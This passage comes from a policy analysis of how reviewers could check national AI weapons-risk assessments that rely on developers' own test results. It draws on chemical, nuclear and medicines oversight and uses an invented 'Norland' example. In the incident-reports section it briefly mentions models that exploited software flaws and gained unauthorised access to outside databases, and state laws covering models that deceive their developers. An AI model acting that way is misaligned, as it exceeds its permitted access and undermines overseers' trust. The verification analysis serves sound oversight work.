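| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

None of the 200 inspections left what the OPCW calls an uncertainty, but many declarations were incomplete. Inspectors recommended fuller information in 108 cases, or 54%, and found issues that needed further attention in 11. Three of the plants didn't qualify for inspection and had been selected because of errors in the declarations. Inspectors select plants in the two lowest-risk groups partly at random, an approach with parallels in nuclear safeguards, so the results also give the OPCW a rough idea of the declarations it hasn't checked. No government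 has a comparable estimate of how often developers' reports on AI models contain errors.

The OPCW can find some errors without inspecting a site, by comparing states' declarations. When a company ships a controlled chemical abroad, both the exporting and the importing state declare the transfer. In the declarations for 2023, 807 transfers were above the reporting threshold, and the two states' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70%. The OPCW can use these disagreements to decide which states to question, though a disagreement doesn't mean that someone diverted the chemical.

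Inspectors rarely test the chemicals themselves, and took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections. When a serious allegation requires chemical analysis, the OPCW can use laboratories that have passed its regular proficiency tests. In 2024 it sent a grenade shell and two soil samples from Ukraine to two such laboratories. Working separately, both found the riot control agent CS in the grenade and in soil from a trench.

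The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, the same as its annual total before the pandemic. But the director-general warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

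A larger weakness is that routine inspectors go only to the plants a state has declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW later concluded that the government of the time had withheld information about its chemical weapons programme. After that government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained much better access. By March 2026 they had visited 20 sites, but more than 100 may have been involved in the programme, and 19 of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved.

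Evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive, even when the government is cooperative. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that it thought might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but the team learned on arrival that they were gone. The authorities later said that someone had removed them in December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

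### What carries over to AI

The nuclear stress tests' common set of questions is the easiest feature to copy. If thirty states answered the same questions about AI and weapons, a reviewer would quickly notice if one left elicitation or the model version out of its answers. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests could supply many of the questions.

Reviewers could also easily repeat the glyphosate study's method, because system cards are public and anyone can compare their text with a national assessment. The software would catch copied paragraphs but would miss a phrase like "moderate uplift" if an official had reworded it. States could make the comparison largely unnecessary by marking developers' statements and putting their own comments beside them, as the BfR did for the manufacturers' studies.

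Study notification would also suit AI. If developers had to register each weapons-risk test before running it, a reviewer could ask about any registered test missing from the system card. The register would need to list only the type of test, the model version and the date.

The OECD's evaluations suggest that foreign experts could assess a government's testers without access to a company's closed model, by watching a national institute test a downloadable one. The experts could also borrow from the OPCW's proficiency tests by training a harmless hidden skill into that model beforehand and checking whether the institute found it. If the institute missed the skill, other governments would have reason to doubt its reassuring results on closed models.

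Mutual acceptance of data would be much harder to achieve, because it depends on standard methods that stay useful for years, and AI tests go out of date quickly. If states had agreed to accept every result from OpenAI's easier version of the virology test, their assessments would all have shared that version's weakness.

Site visits transfer least well to AI. A chemical plant stays in one place, and inspectors can look at its tanks and take a sample, but an inspector in a data centre would see computers and learn very little about the model running on them. A visit to a developer would be useful mainly for reading test records and talking to staff, as the JATR team did at Boeing, or for running the model under agreed conditions.

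Models also change too fast for the timetables in these cases. The nuclear stress tests took about ten months from the operators' first assessments to the final report. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1. By the time a review on the nuclear timetable was finished, the model it examined might no longer be available, unless it was downloadable.

Another difficulty is that reviews of AI companies would be less reciprocal than chemical inspections. The OPCW can inspect chemical plants in eighty states, so many governments that send inspectors abroad also receive them at home. Almost all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so most other states would only be reviewers, and the United States and China would have less to gain from opening their companies to review.

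Finally, the EU's remedy of publishing the studies could be dangerous if applied to AI evaluations. Scientists can re-analyse a published study of tumours in rats, which is of little use to a poisoner, but a published biology test with good answers could give an attacker practical help. Publication would also spoil the test, because later models could learn the questions during training.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have shown that reviewers can work with secret information. One state that declared and destroyed a chemical weapons stockpile asked the OPCW to protect its identity, and the organisation's reports still call it only "a State Party". The inspectors could work there because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them a right of access and binds them to confidentiality. Reviewers of national AI assessments would need the same right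 of access and duty of confidentiality, but no agreement in force provides them.

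## How should reviewers treat a claim that only the developer has tested?

Reviewers can accept such a claim when little depends on it or when it is a warning, but should look for a check when an important reassurance rests on it. The invented Norland assessment shows the scale of the problem. Norland had checked eight of its 40 claims against data or tests, which left 32 that only a developer had tested. For each of these, a reviewer has six options:

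- accept the claim and label it as the developer's
- give it less weight
- record the matter as not assessed
- accept it on condition of spot checks
- rely on another state's check
- ask the developer directly

### Labels, discounts and blanks

Accepting and labelling a claim takes almost no work. The reviewer asks Norland to write, "Company X reports that novices with X-2 were 1.5 times as likely to grow a yeast culture. Norland has not checked this." Readers keep the evidence, which may be the only evidence available on a new closed model. But a minister who repeats the claim in a speech will probably leave out the second sentence, and if 32 of 40 claims carry the same label, readers will soon stop noticing it.

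A reviewer can remove the claim and check which of Norland's conclusions are still supported. Norland's biology finding depends on claim 7, the yeast trial, so the reviewer can report that the finding has no other support. This method is better than giving the claim less weight, which is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to say how much less. Giving every developer's result half weight would treat a trial with twenty people per group like one with two thousand. It would also discount developers' warnings, making some models look safer than their own developers think they are.

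Recording a matter as not assessed protects readers from false reassurance but also discards evidence. If reviewers did this for all 32 claims, the minister would have only one biology claim left and would lose any warning from Company X. This option is best for claims that nobody could check, such as "moderate uplift" with no test, model or date given.

### Why a warning is better evidence than a reassurance

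A developer's admission that its model may be dangerous is usually better evidence than its assurance that the model is safe, partly because companies have more to gain from hiding bad results than good ones. The earlier example of 1,000 invented models shows the effect. The developer's test flagged 140 of the 200 dangerous models and wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 safe ones. Suppose the developer hides half of its worrying results and reports those models as clean.

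| | Developer reports everything | Developer hides half of its worrying results |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a warning | 180, of which 140 are dangerous (78%) | 90, of which 70 are dangerous (78%) |
| Models with a clean report | 820, of which 60 are dangerous (7.3%) | 910, of which 130 are dangerous (14.3%) |

The warnings the developer does publish are as reliable as before, but a model with a clean report is now almost twice as likely to be dangerous.

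Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert to argue that leaders can learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one if the advice is unexpected. For example, when an adviser who usually favours military action opposes an operation, the leader has good reason to worry about it.

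The argument depends on knowing which way the source is biased, and AI developers also have some reason to advertise how powerful their models are. Suppose the developer reports all its worrying results but also reports as dangerous a tenth of the harmless models that passed its tests. It would then issue 256 warnings, of which 140 (55%) would be correct. A warning would be weaker evidence than before, but it would still raise the probability of danger well above the reviewer's initial 20%.

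A capability result is only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends leaving a safety margin.

Clean safeguard results also provide almost no evidence about very rare failures. If one harmful request in 100 gets past a model's filters, 500 random attempts will reveal the weakness more than 99% of the time. If only one in 100,000 gets through, 500 attempts will reveal it about 0.5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that developers can calculate the failure rate below which no test of feasible size would help, and that they should report each result with the claim it supports. It also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

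Some researchers see the asymmetry the other way round. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's view that a model that can't do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may not be dangerous. It might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

Righetti is right about the step from a skill to actual harm. A low score on a basic test is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. But the leading models now do well on many of these tests, so their developers can rarely offer that reassurance. They have to argue instead that a high-scoring model still couldn't replace a scarce expert, which is much harder for a reviewer to accept without an independent check.

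### Asking the developer

Asking the developer is often the quickest way to fill gaps in a source table. Company X knows which version of X-2 it tested, how many runs it discarded and how many people were in each group. The best questions have answers that someone could later check against records. "How many participants did you exclude, and why?" is more useful than "Are you confident in the result?"

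The answers are still the developer's own statements, so they don't verify the claim. Reviewers may be able to check it if the developer also hands over its raw data. But Company X may refuse, and Norland may object if reviewers approach the company without Norland's consent. The simplest solution is to send the questions to both and publish any that go unanswered.

Reviewers should also ask every developer the same questions. If they question only the companies that publish detailed system cards, developers will learn to publish less.

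### How much a spot check can find

With spot checks, the reviewer accepts all 32 claims provisionally and tests a random sample. Suppose four of the claims are wrong and the reviewer checks eight. The reviewer finds no errors only if all four wrong claims are among the 24 left unchecked. The chance that the first wrong claim is among those 24 is 24/32. If it is, 23 of the other 31 places are also unchecked, so the chance for the second is 23/31, and so on:

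24/32 × 23/31 × 22/30 × 21/29 = 0.296

The reviewer therefore misses all four errors about 30% of the time. If only one claim is wrong, the chance of missing it rises to 24/32, or 75%.

Checking eight of the 32 claims and finding no errors would be only modestly reassuring. Even if eight of the 32 were wrong, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 7% of the time.

These figures assume that a check always exposes a wrong claim, which is optimistic for AI because re-running a badly chosen test, such as OpenAI's easier virology test, would only reproduce its misleading result. If each check exposes a wrong claim only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the four errors falls from 70% to 42%, and of finding a single error from 25% to 12.5%.

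Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The operator of a nuclear plant declares how much material each container holds, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, measure a sample of the containers. The IAEA safeguards glossary gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of containers, and β is the agency's maximum acceptable chance of missing a theft. D is the fewest containers a thief would have to tamper with to get a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one nuclear weapon. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the verification level it chooses. The table applies the formula to Norland's 32 claims.

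| Chance of finding an error | Claims to check if four are wrong | Claims to check if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 6 | 16 |
| 90% | 15 | 29 |

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula approximates an exact one. The approximation is close here. With four wrong claims, the exact method used for the 70% figure gives a sample of five claims instead of six for a 50% chance, and 14 instead of 15 for a 90% chance.

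The IAEA can work out D from the amount of material in each container. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented but realistic example of a uranium enrichment plant. Each cylinder of enriched uranium contains 60 kilograms of uranium-235, and a significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so a thief would have to tamper with at least two cylinders to get that much. Reviewers of AI claims have no such minimum. The biology finding depends on claim 7 alone, so a single error there could mislead Norland's government. To have a 90% chance of finding that error through random checks, a reviewer would have to check 29 of the 32 claims.

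Reviewers can avoid much of this work by deliberately choosing the most important claims. If they check claim 7 and draw seven others at random from the remaining 31, they are certain to test the most important claim. If all four errors are elsewhere, the chance of finding at least one falls only slightly, from 70% to 66%.

Sampling is harder against someone trying to cheat. Bevill and colleagues assume that a thief chooses whichever method is least likely to be detected. If the thief empties a few containers, the losses are obvious, but inspectors may not sample those containers. If the thief takes a little from many, inspectors will probably sample some of them, but the losses may be too small to measure. In the enrichment plant example, inspectors made 137 measurements on 1,800 cylinders and had an 11% chance of detecting the best-planned theft. A developer could likewise invent one result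 or make many look slightly better, and the small exaggerations would be difficult to prove.

Reviewers who spot-check AI claims should choose the sample only after the state has filed its assessment, so that nobody can prepare just the claims that will be checked. The IAEA does something similar in some of its short-notice inspections, where operators regularly submit data to a "mailbox" without knowing when inspectors will come. Developers should also agree in advance to provide the records for any claim the reviewers choose. If a developer refuses, reviewers should record that claim as not assessed and say why. Otherwise the developer could hide its weak results by providing records only for its strong ones.

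The time needed depends on the kind of check. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that each of its simplest automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, so one team would need two to four months to do eight in a row. A new uplift trial, which claim 7 would need, could take several weeks. Reviewers with little money could start by re-analysing the developer's raw data.

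### Relying on another state's check

Norland doesn't have to do every check itself. Medicines regulators often use one another's work, and the World Health Organization's guidance on doing this well (WHO 2020) defines reliance as giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment when reaching one's own decision. The regulator that relies on the assessment "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision. If Norland approved a vaccine after reading a Swiss report and the vaccine proved harmful, Norland would still be responsible for the approval.

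Under the WHO guidance, a regulator relying on another's assessment should confirm that the product is the same one. It should also check whether the conclusions apply locally, since a medicine that keeps for two years in Switzerland may spoil sooner in a hot country. It can then review some of the data itself or assess the product jointly with the other regulator. The guidance also recommends relying on the original assessment where possible, and publishing a list of trusted regulators with the reasons for choosing them. Medical device regulators have adopted the approach too, and their international forum cites the WHO guidance (IMDRF, 2026).

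Norland could follow the same steps with a British test of X-2. It would confirm that Britain tested the version sold in Norland, with the same filters if the claim concerns safeguards. It would then check that the test covered the claim made in Norland's assessment. The source table should still credit the test to Britain, however many states rely on it.

This works only if the testing state shares its raw results. WHO's guidance treats lack of access to complete assessments as a major barrier. Under one WHO procedure, regulators in poorer countries can get unredacted reports if the manufacturer agrees. AI testers would need similar arrangements, because a published average doesn't show how hard they tried to get the model's best performance or how they graded its answers. Norland would need the transcripts and settings, and would have to keep them confidential.

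Access to the model must also not depend on one government's permission. In September 2026 a White House request alone put British pre-release testing of new American models in doubt. A developer's home government can always restrict it by law, so no contract removes this risk completely. States could reduce the risk by agreeing on access with both developers and their home governments before a dispute arises, and by having several institutes test each important model. A testing institute should also tell its partners as soon as it loses access. Norland would then know that the British results covered X-2 but not its successor.

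Reviewers can share work and still be able to check it. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, agreed to use common equipment, schedule inspections jointly and share data. The arrangement saved the IAEA money and inspection work, and the IAEA could still verify independently.

### Which option suits which claim

Brundage and colleagues recommend deeper audits where mistakes would be more serious or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Reviewers can apply the same principle to individual claims.

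| Type of claim | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Background detail that affects no conclusion | Accept and label |
| One of several pieces of evidence for a conclusion | Give it less weight and report whether the conclusion survives without it |
| Vague claim with no identifiable test | Ask the state and the developer, then record as not assessed if neither can explain it |
| Large group of moderately important claims | Accept on condition of spot checks |
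| Reassurance on which an important conclusion depends | Require a check by the state or a partner, and record as not assessed until then |
| Developer's warning about its own model | Accept and label, take precautions, and check it when possible |

The table treats false warnings and false reassurances differently because their consequences differ. A government that believes a false warning may restrict a useful model for a few months, but believing a false reassurance about biological weapons could lead to far greater and irreversible harm. Precautions can still be expensive, so a government should check a warning before basing long-term restrictions on it.

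### Would marking claims down punish honest or poor states?

Reviewers could end up penalising Norland for disclosing its sources. Suppose its neighbour files the same 40 claims without saying where they came from. If reviewers mark down only the claims that a state admits to restating, Norland will get the worse review and will probably leave out its source table next year.

Reviewers can solve most of this problem by treating a claim of unknown origin as weaker than a restated one. The neighbour would then do better by naming its sources. Reviewers could also give separate marks for how clearly a state describes its evidence and how strong that evidence is. Norland would score highly for clarity, even though most of its claims remain unchecked.

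A state could lie and enter a developer's test as its own. To discourage this, reviewers could ask for the transcripts behind a random quarter of the entries. A lie about one entry would go undetected three times in four, so the penalty would have to be more than three times the gain to deter lying. Reviewers could, for example, treat every other claim in that state's assessment as being of unknown origin. If reviewers have no right to see any transcripts, this deterrent won't work.

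The objection about poorer states is harder to answer, because a country without a testing institute will have more unchecked claims than Britain, however carefully its officials work. Reviewers can reduce the unfairness by grading the developer's claim once and applying that grade to every state that repeats it, so that Company X's yeast trial counts the same in a rich country's report as in a poor one's. Arguably, the developer should also pay for the missing evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes an argument by Miotti and Wasil that developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries often do.

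Reviewers shouldn't accept weaker evidence from a state just because it is poor, since a mistaken reassurance would also put that state's own people at risk. It would be better to help the state take part in the checking. The IAEA runs a ten-month traineeship that prepares people from countries with little or no nuclear industry to work as inspectors for the agency or at home. An AI programme could offer similar training using downloadable models.

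Some unfairness would remain, because rich states could still run tests that poor ones can't afford. This is tolerable if the review only describes the evidence. But if a country could lose access to AI models or foreign aid because only a small share of its claims had been checked, the review would penalize it for being poor.

### Would accepting them remove the reason to build capacity?

If reviewers accept labelled claims, a finance ministry may ask why it should pay for a testing institute. Without an institute, officials would only read other people's assessments and might eventually be unable to recognize a bad one.

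Experience with medicines gives some reason for optimism. A survey for an international programme of medicines regulators found that relying on other people's work was common, especially among well-resourced authorities, which evidently kept their own expertise. In its guidance, WHO also expects regulators to keep the skills they need for decisions that nobody else can make for them. In AI, a small state would need at least a few people who can read a test critically and judge whether it applies at home, but it wouldn't need to repeat every test of every leading model.

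The comparison is limited because medicines regulators have many experienced partners, while very few states test leading AI models. If those states all waited for someone else's results, only the developers' results would be left. The objection therefore holds for wealthy states that could run tests but choose not to.

A time limit would address part of the problem. Reviewers could accept an important reassurance from a developer in one assessment, but record the matter as not assessed in the next if no state had checked it by then. Small states could meet the deadline by sharing the cost of testing. If thirty of them each paid for a two-week automated check, they would together fund more than a year of testing, which none could easily afford alone.

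## Does reviewing the state's report amount to reviewing the company's self-assessment?

Reviewing a finding that only repeats a developer's result amounts to reviewing the company's self-assessment, usually with less detail than the company's system card gives. But few national reports would contain only such findings. Governments know things about the risk of an attack that AI companies usually don't, such as which groups want a weapon and how hard it is to buy the ingredients.

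### The argument and its premises

The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The state's finding rests on a developer's result.
2. The state did nothing that could have shown the result to be wrong.
3. The reviewer sees only the state's report.
4. The reviewer is therefore judging the developer's account of itself, at second hand.

Findings in the same report can depend on a developer's results to different degrees. In the invented Norland assessment, the finding of "moderate uplift in biology" depends entirely on Company X's yeast trial, while the finding that Y-1 can't complete a simulated attack on an office network comes from Norland's own test. A finding on the overall risk of a biological attack would combine the yeast trial with what Norland's police and intelligence services know.

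Suppose those services think ten groups would try to make a biological weapon, and that controls on materials would stop eight of them. Each of the other two has a 2% chance of success without a model. If X-2 makes success 1.5 times as likely, as its developer estimates, each group's chance rises to 3%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%. If the true factor is 5, each group's chance is 10%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Norland supplied the other three inputs, but if the developer's figure is wrong, the risk could still be about three times as high as Norland thinks.

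The argument assumes that the state did nothing to expose an error. That is true for most of Norland's 40 claims, but the state checked eight of them against data or tests. A reviewer therefore has to decide for each claim whether the argument applies.

A reviewer who finds a restated claim in the state's report can also read the original, because system cards are public. But secrecy can lead a reviewer to underrate a state's work by mistaking a claim the state tested in secret for one it copied. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security partly because of a similar problem. Governments often don't publish their rules in these areas, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist.

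Even where all three premises hold, the reviewer can judge the state's own reasoning. For example, they could object that a trial with twenty people per group doesn't justify the word "moderate", or that Norland ignored chemical weapons. Such objections wouldn't establish whether the factor of 1.5 was right.

### What a state can add without running a test

A government without a testing institute can still contribute evidence, though most of it concerns the wider risk and not the model.

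| What the state can add | Does it bear on what the model can do? | Does it bear on the wider risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to demand documents | Yes, if officials obtain the test records | Somewhat, through records of attempted misuse |
| Penalties for false statements | Indirectly, by making developers' claims more believable | Very little |
| Intelligence on who seeks weapons | Rarely | Yes |
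| Incident reports | Yes, when something happens | Yes |
| Controls on materials and laboratories | No | Yes |

Officials with a legal power to demand documents can obtain the discarded runs, group sizes and records of internal doubts that a system card leaves out, and recalculate the result. But the power works only against companies that want to do business in the country. If Norland threatened to exclude Company X, the company might decide that keeping its customers there wasn't worth complying.

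Penalties deter false statements only if they are large and someone can discover the lie. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion tells a lie that has a one in ten chance of being discovered. Its expected fine is at most €60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California, which is trivial for a company of that size. Penalties for lying also don't apply when a company honestly reports a score from a badly chosen test, such as OpenAI's easier virology test.

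Intelligence on who seeks weapons helps estimate how many people might misuse a model. It would provide evidence about the model itself only in unusual cases, such as if police seized a group's computer and found that a model had solved a problem the group could not. States can share some of this material with international reviewers. After secret nuclear sites were discovered in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from member states while keeping its own ability to check it. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, limited access to a few people and punished leaks. States could also brief the director general privately.

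Incident reports can be better evidence of a capability than any developer's test. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

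But an absence of incidents proves little. If a model would lead to one biological attack every 20 years on average, there is a 95% chance that a given year will pass without one. Narrow definitions of an incident make an absence of reports even less informative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares a June draft of a federal law with the laws in California and New York, explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. But a company might not have to report a user who came close to making a weapon and gave up.

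Controls on materials and laboratories can reduce the risk even if the developer's result is wrong. Groups of exporting countries already restrict sales of certain chemicals and of equipment for chemistry and biology, and agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. If Norland's controls stopped nine of the ten groups instead of eight, the chance of a successful attack would fall by about half, whether X-2's true factor was 1.5 or 5. But a capable model might help someone get round the controls, an ability that Anthropic's test of evading DNA manufacturers' checks was meant to measure.

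### Would the finding have differed if the developer's result had been false?

To sort real assessments, a reviewer can imagine that the developer published the same results but the truth was different, and ask whether the state's report would have changed. Company X reports a factor of 1.5, but suppose that X-2 actually makes novices five times as likely to succeed. Norland copied the figure, so it would still have written "moderate uplift". If Norland had run a large enough trial of its own, it would probably have noticed the difference and written something else.

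The reviewer should ask officials at which step they would have found the error. "We recounted the successes from the transcripts" is a good answer, but "our experts found the result plausible" is a poor one.

The answer can also depend on why the company's result is wrong. A government with the transcripts could have found an arithmetic error in OpenAI's virology scores, but it could not have learned from them that the test was too easy. A reviewer should therefore ask separately whether the score was calculated correctly and whether the test was a good one.

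The question is useful only for findings about what a model can do. A finding that Norland's laboratories lock up their dangerous pathogens would be the same whatever X-2 could do, but that finding doesn't rely on Company X.

Three of the government documents discussed earlier give different answers:

- AISI's finding on virology protocols passes, because the institute measured the effect itself and would have got a different figure if the models had been much weaker.
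- The finding by California's expert group fails, because the group would presumably have cited the same company reports if they had been wrong.
- The US Department of Homeland Security's finding on molecular design is undecided until a reviewer asks the department what evidence it used.

A finding that fails adds nothing to the developer's own evidence, as in the example of the thirty states. The reviewer can either examine how the state oversees developers or go to the developers directly.

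### Certifying the state's oversight

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. Its staff would check whether a state had put international safety standards into law and could reliably enforce them. They would not decide whether a particular model gives novices moderate uplift.

The proposal is modeled on existing bodies in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how each state oversees its airlines, and the US can ban a country's airlines if its government doesn't meet ICAO standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, judges states on 11 outcomes as well as on the laws they have passed.

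For AI, Trager and colleagues sketch a system in which states would license the most powerful models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Participating states could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states and stop exporting advanced chips to those states. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but their own governments would still impose any penalties.

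A regulator's powers and staffing change more slowly than AI models do, which helps a reviewer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends emphasising criteria of lasting value for this reason and adjusting the technical ones as AI changes. Certifiers would also need access to fewer company secrets than someone testing a model.

The main objection is that a state can follow sound procedures and still pass on a false result. In the licensing system that Trager and colleagues sketch, either the company or a third party would evaluate a new model, so a state could earn its certificate while basing its findings on companies' self-assessments. Cihon and colleagues describe two common ways that certification fails. An organisation may not do what its certificate implies, or it may do so without achieving the programme's goals. An example of the second failure is the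 certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which the US authority legally delegated much of the work to the manufacturer.

Certifiers could reduce this risk by testing whether officials catch deliberate errors in sample reports from developers. They should also check how often a regulator has used its powers. Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while letting government bodies verify their claims. They add that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system, a need that a certifier who read only the statute could overlook.

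Certification would also reveal little about most of the states that file assessments. Norland, for example, has no leading developer to oversee, so the quality of its findings would depend mainly on American or Chinese oversight. Trade restrictions would be a weak way to improve that oversight. A country can usually replace an airline it bans as unsafe, but if it refused all AI from the United States and China, it would lose almost all the leading models.

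### Reviewing developers directly

Reviewing the company's self-assessment directly would avoid much duplicated work. If thirty states each restated the same 26 claims, reviewers would have 780 entries to read, but they could check the original claims once and apply the results to every report.

There are also few enough developers to make this feasible. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for American regulation, counts roughly five leading ones. It argues that with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. It also warns that a rule requiring approval before release would be only as strong as the American testing centre's capacity to keep up with new models. An international team would have the same difficulty and would also have to cover Chinese developers.

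Direct review also answers the sceptical argument more fully than certification does, because the reviewers would no longer depend on the company's account. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to lift inspections. He said people might trust the sign in a lift less if it named the building's owner as the inspector.

But home states may refuse to let outsiders in. Trager and colleagues think an international body that examined the most advanced companies would probably spread technical secrets, so they leave that work to home governments. Some states might use the reviews to learn about a rival's technology. Britain's temporary loss of access in September 2026 suggests that even a close ally can't count on access.

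The nuclear example is less encouraging than it looks because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, whereas the most important AI inspections would be in the most powerful states. The IAEA's precautions with intelligence could help, but Trager and colleagues expect leading states would still withhold some information.

As a compromise, the home state's testers could run the tests while a few foreign reviewers watch and inspect the records. The reviewers wouldn't need a copy of the model, but the home state would need testers with real access to it and permission to share their findings.

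### What home states required in December 2026

None of the main American and European measures gives foreign reviewers a right to see anything beyond what is public. The table compares them.

| Measure | Status | Who tests or audits | What a foreign reviewer might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor that the company hires | Whatever the company or auditor publishes |
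| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies | Government test results, if Washington shares them |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations | Knowledge that a regulator approved the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Independent verification organisations | Their findings, if published |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Test results, if the Commission publishes them |

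SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord with President Trump in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the launch, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

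The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

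The auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive the report in 2028 and still keep its promise. The dated commitments also don't include publishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair when companies choose their own auditors. Even a good audit of internal controls might not include a new measurement of what a model could contribute to a weapon.

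The three proposals before Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the law would require.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Of these three measures, the evaluators would produce the most useful evidence for a foreign reviewer, because the US government could check the developer's result itself.

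Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028. Anthropic released its last two Mythos models about two months apart, and at that pace it would release nine more during those 18 months.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues point out that both bills rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). How much a reviewer could learn from these organisations would depend on who chose them, what access they had and whether they could publish.

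The EU has the strongest powers already in force. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from developers. If the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the Commission can test the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers could produce the kind of check that most national assessments lack, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules keep the underlying documents from experts appointed by an international body. The Commission could still help these experts without a new law. For each model it tests, it could probably publish the version, date, type of access and overall result, much as AISI does, without revealing trade secrets or dangerous details.
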